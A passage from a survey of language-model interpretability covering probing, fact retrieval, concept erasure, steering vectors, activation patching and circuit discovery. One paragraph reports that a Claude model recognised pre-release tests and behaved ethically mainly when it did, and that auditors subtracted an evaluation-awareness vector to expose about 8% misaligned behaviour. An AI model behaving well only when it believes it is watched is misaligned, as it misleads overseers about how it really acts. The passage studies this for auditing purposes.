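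The paper then replaced the main verb's activation with one from another sentence, and the probe's distances within the clause and across its boundary changed in opposite directions. This shows that the main verb affects how the model represents the clause, but not that the distances affect which words the model outputs.

### Layers ordered like a pipeline

Older NLP systems first labelled parts of speech, then worked out the grammatical structure, then identified who did what to whom (semantic roles), and finally decided which expressions referred to the same thing (coreference). Tenney, Das and Pavlick found in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) that BERT's layers followed the same order.

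For each of eight tasks, they trained a series of probes, giving each probe access to one more layer than the last. They recorded how much each new layer raised the score and used these gains to compute an average:

> expected layer = Σ (layer number × gain at that layer) ÷ Σ (gain at each layer)

If layer 1 adds 6 points, layer 2 adds 3 and layer 10 adds 1, the expected layer is (6 + 6 + 10) ÷ 10, or 2.2. Parts of speech came earliest, followed by grammatical structure, semantic roles and coreference. Tenney and colleagues also trained probes on all layers at once, and the layers those probes weighted most heavily gave the same order.

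Individual sentences often did not follow the pipeline order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a city, and switched to an organisation, the sports team, only after its semantic role had become clear. In the pipeline order, the label would be settled before the role. Tenney and colleagues also found that most examples in many tasks could be solved in the first few layers, probably with shallow cues. A task's expected layer could therefore be high because its dataset contains many hard examples, even if BERT solves the easy ones in the same layers as it does for other tasks.

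In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined this study and a similar one, and concluded that the tidy separation "lacks conclusive empirical support". They found stronger regularities with their own probe, which accounts for a token's position in the sentence, the stage of the probe's training and the random seed, as well as the layer. They still think BERT's structure has a linguistic basis, but doubt that layer depth is the right way to explain it.

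*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) gives another reason for caution. Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of a small model called Pythia, with nine training runs of each. The heads appeared at about the same point in training, after roughly 2 billion tokens, but the layers they appeared in varied considerably more, especially between sizes. A claim about particular layers therefore needs to be checked in each new model.

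That check is incomplete for LLMs. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) describes the pipeline as established for BERT and GPT-2 and probes newer models layer by layer. It tests word identity and inflection, which come at the start of the old pipeline. No recent study seems to have repeated all eight original tasks on current LLMs, so it is still unclear whether their layers follow the same order.

### Facts by filling in the blank

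BERT learned by filling in hidden words, so a researcher can test its knowledge with a sentence such as "Dante was born in ___". Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, wrote one template for each type of fact and filled it with thousands of examples. In their largest collection, the larger BERT's first choice was correct for 32.3% of facts. Always giving the most common answer for each type would score 22.0%, and a conventional system that extracted facts from text, with generous help in matching names, scored 33.8%. They suggested that language models might one day replace such systems, but warned that BERT could have learned only which names occur together.

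They considered their score a lower bound because different wording might bring out more facts. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) searched for better prompts and raised accuracy from 31.1% to 39.6%.

Other researchers argued that the scores were too high. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, noticed that BERT correctly gave French as the native language of Jean Marais but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. They removed questions whose answer appeared in the subject's name, such as who makes the Apple Watch, and questions about people whose names suggested the answer. Without these questions, the smaller BERT's score fell from 29.2% to 20.2%.

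Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, also suspected the prompts. They built a new dataset in which every possible answer to a type of question was correct equally often. BERT's score fell from 30.36% to 16.47%, but the overall distribution of its answers hardly changed. The five answers it gave most often for each type still made up 52% of its predictions, although the five most common correct answers now covered only 8% of the questions. Even with the subject's name hidden, BERT tended to rank much the same answers highly.

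Searching for better prompts could make this worse. When BERT was tested on where people had worked, the prompt "x used to work in y" scored 11.01% on the original dataset, while "x was born in y" scored 40.25%. The second prompt is about birthplace, but it makes BERT favour cities that are often the right answer. At least part of the improvement that Jiang and colleagues found therefore came from prompts that matched the dataset's common answers. Still, always giving the most common answer in the balanced dataset would score under 2%, so BERT's 16.47% suggests that it had learned some facts, or at least could predict answers well from names.

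Later work returns to these problems. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's `Factual' Predictions* (2022) lists inconsistent answers to paraphrased and negated questions among the objections. *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (2024) finds that prompt bias inflates results even on the dataset from which Poerner and colleagues removed the helpful names, but has little influence on the balanced dataset. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) asks each question with several prompts and measures their bias by replacing the subject with meaningless tokens. In one set of prompts asking what kind of thing something is, "science" got an average probability of 8.30%, but 52.79% with one wording.

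LLMs have made it much harder to doubt the broad claim that a language model can store facts, as GPT-3's results on TriviaQA already suggested. The original percentages for BERT have held up less well because they didn't separate knowledge from guessing. Much of the research has since moved to where models store facts and whether people can edit them.

### From grammar to reasoning and deception

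The success of LLMs made some of the old questions seem less urgent. In *Has It All Been Solved?*, Ignat, Jin and colleagues (2023), from a laboratory at the University of Michigan, tried to answer students who wondered what was left to study. They listed 45 research directions, including multi-step reasoning, culture-specific knowledge and how children learn language from so little data. They also asked whether a model that has memorised a pattern of reasoning is really reasoning. Linzen and colleagues had faced a similar problem with grammar, since a network could choose the right form of most verbs without having learned what a subject is.

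BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* for 2026 shows the change. Only one of its 16 topics is explicitly about linguistic properties of word representations. Others include reasoning, memorisation, steering and the failures of LLMs. The workshop also invited attempts to reproduce established results with controls such as random networks, and the pipeline finding would be a good candidate.

Safety researchers added questions about what a model believes, what it is trying to do and whether it is deceiving someone. These matter more to most people than whether it writes "is" or "are". They are also harder to test, because researchers cannot look up whether a model intended to deceive, whereas the rules of grammar establish that "keys" needs "are".

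### What linguistic theory still offers

Linguistic theory has arguably become less relevant to interpretability. LLMs learned fluent grammar without the explicit training that Linzen and colleagues recommended, and researchers can infer little about a model's performance from probing it for syntax. Linguistic categories may also be the wrong units for analyzing models. Trott thinks findings about induction heads are good candidates to carry over between models, partly because researchers defined these heads by what they do with tokens rather than by abstract human concepts.

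Grammar remains useful for experiments because it supplies pairs of sentences that differ in one controlled way and have a known right answer. Trott cites research that tracked the circuits for several tasks, including agreement, through the training of Pythia models and found that the circuits developed on similar schedules in models of different sizes. Linguistic theory can also suggest hypotheses that researchers might not otherwise think to test, such as that clause type affects the structural probe's distances.

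CausalGym, a benchmark that Arora, Jurafsky and Potts published in 2024, uses grammar to test interpretability methods. For example, a method is used to find a direction in the activations that represents whether the subject is singular or plural. The researcher copies the part of the activation along that direction from "The key to the cabinet" into "The keys to the cabinet" and checks whether the model now prefers "is" to "are". A probe might identify number perfectly and still yield a direction that has little effect on the verb. The method that did best, distributed alignment search, learns its direction by training on the effect of such swaps, which gives it an advantage on this benchmark. LIME probably had a similar advantage on ERASER's deletion tests.

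## Erasing and adding directions in a model's activations

CausalGym's tests assume that a property such as grammatical number corresponds to a direction in a model's activations. NLP researchers already used this idea before BERT, when they did arithmetic on word vectors. If a property has a direction, a researcher can erase the property by removing that direction or strengthen it by adding more of the direction. It is harder to tell whether the property is really gone and what else has changed.

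### From analogies to debiasing

A word embedding represents a word with the same vector in every sentence. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found that a relation between words often corresponds to a constant offset between their vectors. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector very close to "queen". They used these offsets to solve almost 40% of their grammatical analogies.

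In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), Mikolov, Chen and colleagues then built a test of nearly 20,000 analogies. On questions about common words, accuracy rose from 13.4% to 50.4% as they lengthened the vectors from 50 numbers to 600 and trained on more text. They excluded the words in the question when searching for the word nearest to the result of the vector arithmetic.

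Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, took their title from an analogy that the same arithmetic produces. (They also point out that, without the rule about leaving words out, the answer is often just a word from the question, so the offsets can be small compared with the gaps between words.) To find a gender direction, they took the differences between ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", and computed the direction that accounted for most of the variation among them. If w is a vector of length one in that direction and h is the vector of a word, this projection removes the part of h that lies along w:

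> h′ = h − (w · h)w

Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the gender direction from the vectors of words that should be gender-neutral. They also adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word was equally close to both. The share of the top 150 she–he analogies that crowd workers judged to be stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%. The embedding now completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "physician" instead of "nurse". Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogies changed by at most 0.4 points, so the side effects looked negligible.

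A projection can remove a direction completely and still leave the property easy to read. Suppose word vectors have two coordinates. The first is the gender direction, so w = (1, 0), and the second is something that tends to go with gender in the training text, such as care work:

| Word | Before | After the projection |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (2, 3) | (0, 3) |
| receptionist | (3, 2) | (0, 2) |
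| captain | (−2, −3) | (0, −3) |
| boss | (−3, −2) | (0, −2) |

The first coordinate is now zero for all four words, but the sign of the second still separates them into the same two groups.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found this pattern in real embeddings. They took the 500 words with the strongest female bias and the 500 with the strongest male bias, and used a clustering algorithm to sort their debiased vectors into two groups. The groups matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A classifier trained on 1,000 debiased words predicted the original bias of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy. Accuracy was 96.5% for another set of embeddings, whose developers had tried to confine gender to one removable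 coordinate during training.

Bolukbasi and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem, which they called indirect bias. They estimated that gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". But their estimate measured only similarity along the gender direction, so it left out any gender information stored elsewhere. Removing that direction was also bound to produce good results on any measure based on it.

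### Erasing more than one direction

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) used probes to find the directions to remove. Its method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear probe to predict the property and projects out the direction that the probe uses. It then trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than guessing the most common label. After ten rounds, a linear probe could identify a word's gender bias with only 54.4% accuracy. Removing ten directions chosen by hand, from pairs like "she" and "he", left the accuracy at 80.7%.

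After 35 rounds of INLP, which was designed to defeat linear probes, linear accuracy had fallen to 49.3% and the clusters had disappeared. But a small non-linear network still recovered the bias with 85.0% accuracy. If, for example, female-biased words lay at −2 and 2 along some direction and male-biased words at −1 and 1, no cut-off would separate the two groups, but a network that responds to distance from zero would. The words around a profession also still reflected its original bias, though the correlation fell from 0.852 to 0.734.

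Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test whether a model uses the information that a probe finds. They erased a property from BERT's final activations and then had BERT predict each word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Without any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly, since in this experiment it could see them:

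| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed, of 768 | Word prediction after random removal (%) | Word prediction after removing the property (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
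| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, but erasing that information slightly improved BERT's word predictions. Erasing coarse parts of speech hurt those predictions far more than erasing random directions did. BERT then often predicted content words where grammatical ones belonged, such as "rotate" instead of "and". Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no relation to how much BERT used the property at this stage.

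The first row of the table is much weaker evidence. Erasing 738 directions leaves BERT with only 30, and removing 738 random directions does nearly as much damage. Elazar and colleagues also gave the erased labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered to 97.3% for coarse parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations must have removed other information too.

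The erasure was also incomplete. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. The later layers probably rebuilt the property from traces that linear probes had missed.

### A smaller cut

INLP needs many rounds because a probe's direction usually differs from the direction between the two groups' means, so each projection leaves some of the difference behind. *LEACE* proves that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean. In the example with four words, the means are (2.5, 2.5) and (−2.5, −2.5), so the direction to remove is the diagonal through them. Removing it moves "nurse" and "boss" to (−0.5, 0.5), and "receptionist" and "captain" to (0.5, −0.5). One projection therefore erases the grouping but keeps "nurse" and "receptionist"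 distinct.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had already compared a single projection of this kind with 35 rounds of INLP. It protected against linear probes about equally well and disturbed the words' neighbours less. *LEACE* (2023) then found the edit that changes the activations least on average:

> h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the mean activation. The matrix W rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions, P picks out the directions that correlate with the property, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

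*LEACE* also repeats the amnesic probing experiment with 18 part-of-speech tags. INLP removed 360 dimensions without fully erasing the part-of-speech information, whereas LEACE removed only 17. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, but LEACE's smaller edit had little effect until layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. INLP's peak at layer 6 may therefore have had little to do with parts of speech.

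Because the edit is so small, researchers can apply it at every layer. Doing this with INLP would reduce the output to gibberish. Erasing linear information about parts of speech at every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An older method that also removes all of this information raised the error to 3.24, so anyone using only that method would have greatly overestimated how much LLaMA relies on parts of speech.

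Even so, LEACE offers no guarantee against non-linear probes, and its developers suspect that no general method can hide a property from all such probes without damaging the rest of the representation. LEACE can also miss linear information within a subgroup. Suppose female nurses lie at 1 along some direction and male nurses at −1, while for engineers the positions are reversed. If the four groups are the same size, the means for women and men are both zero, so LEACE removes nothing. A probe trained only on nurses could still identify every woman among them. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) studies this kind of leak and requires erasure to hold within each group that matters for the task. Ravfogel and colleagues had warned of the problem in 2020 and adapted INLP by training each round's probe on a single profession.

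### Adding a direction

Steering pushes activations along a direction, to change what the model writes:

> h′ = h + aw

The number a sets the strength, and a negative value subtracts the vector. Subtracting shifts every activation by the same amount, so unlike erasing, it preserves the differences between them along w. If two activations lie at 3 and 1 along w, subtracting 2 moves them to 1 and −1, and a probe with an adjusted threshold can separate them as well as before. The model's behaviour changes because the thresholds in the later layers stay the same.

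Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, found steering vectors by optimisation. For each sentence in a set, they adjusted a vector until the smallest GPT-2 produced that sentence given only a start marker and the vector. Adding the vector in the middle layers reproduced the sentences almost perfectly, with a BLEU score above 99, compared with 34 when they added it to the token vectors at the bottom. A few hundred numbers can therefore closely control the model's output, but this doesn't show that GPT-2 uses these directions itself, since the search chose them for the output they produced.

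Subramani and colleagues also applied the arithmetic of word analogies to whole sentences. They averaged the vectors of 100 positive reviews, subtracted the average for 100 negative ones, and added the difference to the vector of a new sentence. "The desserts were very bland" became "the desserts were very tasty". When they added the difference at high strength, the model often repeated itself. One attempt to make a sentence negative produced "the taste is bitter and bitter taste is bitter taste is bitter".

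Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, built steering vectors without optimisation. To make a vector for affection, they ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the second set from the first. They scaled the difference and added it to the activations at the same layer while the model processed a user's prompt. Without the vector, GPT-2 XL continued "I hate you because" with an insult. With it, the model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." A vector for weddings, added at the best layer, raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to over 90%.

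Turner and colleagues also looked for side effects. On Meta's OPT model, steering lowered a toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112, but the text became less fluent and less relevant to the prompt. They report that steering preserved general knowledge, which they tested with part of the fill-in-the-blank dataset that Petroni and colleagues had used on BERT. A test like this can detect lost facts but would miss a change in how cautious the model is, for example.

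Saphra and Wiegreffe trace steering vectors back to the word analogies of 2013. Later in the same year as Turner and colleagues' work, Zou and colleagues presented "representation engineering", a name that drew complaints about neglect of earlier research. Turner and colleagues describe representation engineering as a range of techniques for deriving steering vectors and controlling models by editing activations or by optimisation. Li and colleagues had meanwhile connected steering to probing by using probes to find attention heads that respond differently to true and false statements, then steering those heads towards truth.

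### Was it worth the trouble?

A steering vector can change the output in the intended way and still be less useful than a sentence in the prompt. *AxBench* (2025) compares steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning on the same task, working a given concept into the answer to an unrelated instruction. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) report in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that prompting and fine-tuning often did better than interpretability methods in this comparison. In Turner's earlier experiments with OPT, by contrast, prompting made the text *more* toxic, with a score of 0.200. The results probably differ at least partly because developers now train LLMs to follow instructions.

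*AxBench*'s results were especially poor for directions from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which learn a large dictionary of directions without labels. This may be partly due to how researchers picked the directions. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labelled them with a supervised procedure and came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of parameters.

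A direction's label can mislead. In the May 2026 issue of *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Nicholas Turner describe two learned directions that both seemed to represent "green". Both were active on similar text and favoured similar output words. Suppressing one changed the model's answer about the colour of grass from "Green" to "Red". Suppressing the other left that answer unchanged, but changed the model's hex code for green to the code for blue. Someone who tested only the question about grass would have concluded that the second direction had no effect.

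*AxBench* tests whether steering can add a concept, so it provides little evidence about how well subtraction removes one. Anthropic needed to remove a concept in 2025, when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. Telling the model in a prompt that it was not being tested could easily have made it more suspicious, so Anthropic's interpretability team instead subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness. The measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8%.

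Incomplete removal matters less here than it did for debiasing. A hiring system that can still infer gender may still discriminate, whereas the auditors only had to weaken the model's suspicion enough to show that 0% was misleading. If some suspicion remained, the true rate may well be higher than 8%. Side effects are a bigger concern, because a vector that also made the model less cautious would raise the rate even if its suspicion stayed the same. Subtracting random vectors of the same length can rule out general damage, similar to the control Elazar and colleagues ran with random directions. Auditors could check for a specific effect on caution by subtracting the vector in conversations that the model already takes to be real, where its behaviour should stay the same.

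## Causal interventions and circuits

An auditor who steers a model chooses the vector and its strength, so the altered activations may be unlike any the model produces on its own. Activation patching reduces this problem by replacing an activation with one the same model computed on another input. Researchers have used it to investigate which components produce a behaviour, and then to map those components and their connections as a circuit.

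### Patching one activation at a time

Take the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A good language model continues with "Mary". To find out which components are responsible, a researcher needs a second prompt of the same length with a different answer, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The researcher measures the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" in three runs:

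1. Run the original (clean) prompt and save all the activations. Suppose the logit difference is 3.
2. Run the changed (corrupted) prompt. The model now prefers "John", and the difference is −1.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the output of one attention head at the last token with the value saved in step 1. Let the later layers compute as usual. Suppose the difference is now 2.

> recovery = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted) = (2 + 1) ÷ (3 + 1) = 75%

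Restoring this one head's output therefore recovers three quarters of the difference between the two prompts. Repeating step 3 for each head and token shows where the relevant information is.

The percentages on such a map don't have to add up to 100. Each of two heads may recover nearly everything alone if either is enough to produce "Mary", or nothing alone if the model needs both. Researchers can also copy corrupted activations into the clean run to test which components the model needs. Two interchangeable heads would then both look unimportant, because the model can still use one when the other is corrupted.

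### From gender bias to causal abstraction

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues took this method from statistics in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). Statisticians use mediation analysis to separate the routes by which a cause has its effect. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which affects the disease too. In a language model, the input corresponds to the drug, and a neuron or an attention head corresponds to the aspirin.

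In an example from Vig and colleagues, a model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "The nurse said that", a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio is 13.1. To measure a neuron's indirect effect (step 3 above), they kept "nurse" in the text, set the neuron to the value it has for "man", and recorded how much the ratio changed.

They also patched attention weights in the smallest standard GPT-2, using sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. Changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them. As a control, they repeated the analysis on a GPT-2 with random weights, much as Zhang and Bowman had done for probes. Replacing professions with "man" or "woman" had almost no effect on that model's pronoun predictions (0.12 on their scale, against 112 for the trained model), and no small group of heads stood out.

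Geiger and colleagues presented a similar technique, the interchange intervention, at the BlackboxNLP workshop in 2020. They wanted to know whether a component plays a specific part in an algorithm, which is a stronger claim than that it matters. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain the idea with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y, stores the sum at some location, and then adds z. To test this, researchers run the network on 4, 5 and 6 and copy the activation at that location into a run on 1, 2 and 3. If the location holds x + y, the network should now output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the output matches the prediction for every pair of inputs, and a similar test works for z, the simple algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network.

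Geiger and colleagues applied this to models that judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, using sentences full of words like "every", "no" and "not". A BERT model got 88.5% right on a hard test set, and an LSTM got 46.3%. Interchange interventions showed that BERT partly followed the tree-shaped logical procedure that generated the correct answers, while the LSTM did not. They also built a small network in which a probe finds information that has no causal role, and another in which integrated gradients can't distinguish two components with different roles. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the approach into a general theory, which also covers variables spread over many neurons, and proposes it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

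The method has many names, including causal tracing and resample ablation, which has probably made its history harder to follow. Later researchers have sometimes credited it to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), but that paper cites Vig and colleagues for the approach. Meng and colleagues added a particular way to corrupt the input and a striking application.

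### Where facts are stored and where edits work

Meng and colleagues looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts such as the Space Needle's location in Seattle. They added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" in the prompt, then restored clean activations and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one hidden state, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. Around that position, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered up to 1.6.

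They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of its name, and tested this by changing a fact. An MLP's last step multiplies the vector of its neurons' values, k, by a matrix W. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats W as a lookup table, in which k identifies the subject and Wk contains facts about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME searches for an output v\* that makes the model answer "Paris", and then changes the matrix:

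> W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)uᵀ

Here k\* is the vector for the Space Needle. ROME chooses u to satisfy uᵀk\* = 1, which makes W′k\* equal v\*, and to change the output for typical vectors of other subjects as little as possible.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements. After the edit, GPT-2 XL rated the new answer more probable than the original in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they reworded the prompt. For prompts about similar subjects, it still rated the correct answer more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also reached 100% on the edited statements but only 40.4% on similar subjects. ROME worked best in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, which Meng and colleagues took as confirmation that facts are stored there.

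Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested fact by fact whether causal tracing predicts where an edit will work best. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could state correctly. Causal tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, where the usual methods edit. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, an edit at layer 6 should work best for the facts that tracing places there. But the correlation between the tracing result and edit success at layer 6 was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

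ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. This makes the missing correlation less surprising, but the original argument still fails, because if an edit works at almost any layer, its success at one layer can't confirm that the fact was stored there. They also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation in edit success. It explained the most when the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite a noisy subject, which is almost the same task as the tracing experiment.

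Hase and colleagues still consider causal tracing informative about where a model carries factual information while it processes a prompt. They think the best place to intervene is a separate question, and suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some happen to. Their evidence comes from two models and short English prompts, but it undermines the common practice of validating a claim about where something is located by changing the model there.

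### The indirect-object circuit

Patching single components shows where information is, but not how the components work together. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain a whole behaviour from input to output. The team, mostly from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, studied how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John, a task they called indirect object identification (IOI). The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of their sentences, with an average difference of 3.56.

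They worked backwards from the output. Ordinary patching mixes a head's direct effect on the logits with its effect through later heads, so they developed path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen connections. Having found the heads that write the answer, they looked for the heads that influence those, and so on. The main part of the circuit has three steps:

| Heads | Token they work at | Token they mostly attend to | What they do |
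|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | second "John" | first "John" | signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| S-inhibition heads | last token | second "John" | change the queries of the name movers so that they avoid "John" |
| Name mover heads | last token | "Mary" | copy the name they attend to into the output |

The complete circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups. Some heads had surprising roles. Induction heads, which normally continue a repeated pattern, here helped signal the position of the first "John". Other heads lowered the logit of "Mary", and the researchers guessed that these limit the penalty for confident mistakes. When the researchers removed all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because "backup" heads took over. Someone who tested importance only by removing heads could have concluded that the name movers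 hardly matter.

Wang and colleagues cited Jain and Wallace's work on attention as a warning that explanations can mislead, and set three criteria for their own:

- *Faithfulness*: the circuit should do the task as well as the whole model. They replaced the heads outside the circuit with average activations from sentences containing three unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference.
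- *Completeness*: circuit and model should remain similar when both lose the same heads. This held when the researchers removed random sets of heads or a whole group. But a search for the worst case found sets whose removal made the two differ by up to 3.09, almost as much as the original difference of 3.56.
- *Minimality*: every head should contribute. Each of them changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference in some test.

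A simpler circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that lower the right answer's logit, differed from the model by only 0.1 in logit difference, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. It scored better on faithfulness even though it left out heads that the model uses, and the completeness tests easily showed that it was incomplete. The account also omits the MLPs, which the researchers left untouched. Removing all the MLPs after the first layer made the model unable to do the task.

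The circuit did lead to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, also repeating the other name should cause more errors. When the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one about John's gift, so that both names occurred twice, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they added a third "John" instead of a second "Mary", the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

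IOI has since become a standard test case in interpretability research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer from GPT-5 that describes the circuit's main groups of attention heads but wrongly credits the work to Anthropic. An AI agent that appears to discover this circuit may therefore be recalling it from training data.

### Automated search and the return of gradients

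Wang's team found their circuit by hand. Conmy and colleagues automated the search in 2023 with a program that works backwards from the output and drops each connection whose removal barely changes the model's predictions. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections between its heads and MLPs, counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately. Testing each connection requires a separate run of the model, which is impractical for much larger models.

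Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all these effects at once. It needs one run on each of the two prompts, plus one backward pass to compute how sensitive the logit difference is to each activation:

> estimated effect = (activation from the other prompt − current activation) · gradient

Attribution patching is gradient times input with a different baseline, so it has the same weakness. Sundararajan and colleagues criticized plain gradients using a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. Suppose the activation fed into this function is 2 on the current prompt and 0 on the other. Patching would lower the output by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so attribution patching estimates no effect. Integrated gradients averages the gradient between 0 and 2, which is 0.5, and multiplies it by the change in activation, −2, to get the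 correct answer of −1.

Circuit researchers adopted the same remedy, and integrated gradients, a 2017 method for scoring the words of an input, became a standard tool for scoring the connections inside a network. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. The first averages gradients while moving the token vectors from one prompt to another, and the second does so while moving internal activations.

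### What a patching result depends on

Every patching result compares two inputs, so changing the corrupted prompt can change the circuit. In the example at the start, both prompts mention Mary and John, one of them twice. A head that only detects whether a sentence contains names would have the same output on both, so its recovery would be 0%, even if the model could not do the task without it. Corrupting the prompt with noise or unrelated names might reveal that head. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) conclude that the corrupted input largely defines the task. For example, if it replaces a name with a random one, the experiment is about preferring the right name to a random one, which is a different task from producing the right name.

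The results also depend on the replacement value. Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they set heads' outputs to zero, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output. The same worry applied to blanked-out words in saliency tests, and it's one reason many researchers prefer to substitute activations from a real input.

A further problem arises when researchers patch only one direction of an activation instead of the whole vector. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a patch can succeed in a place the model does not use. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first differs between the prompts, but no later component reads it. The second could change the answer, but it is zero on both prompts:

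| | First coordinate (unread) | Second coordinate (dormant) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted prompt | −1 | 0 |
| Corrupted, after patching along the diagonal | 0 | 1 |

The two prompts' activations differ by √2 along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2, so patching along v adds (1, 1) to (−1, 0). The second coordinate becomes 1 and the answer changes, which makes v look like the direction where the model stores the relevant information. Patching the whole activation would give (1, 0) and leave the answer unchanged.

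Makelov and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Using distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that did best on CausalGym, they found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names, though that layer contributed almost nothing to the circuit. They argue that such directions should be common in MLP layers, whose output matrices map many directions to zero. They don't reject DAS, because it also found a direction in the residual stream that passed further checks, but they recommend additional evidence about how the rest of the model uses a direction.

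Their result may also explain why ROME works in so many layers, since an edit can create a working pathway where the model had none. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that people can still use directions found by DAS to predict and control the model. They reasonably defend the directions' usefulness, but concede that a direction can be useful without faithfully describing how the model works.

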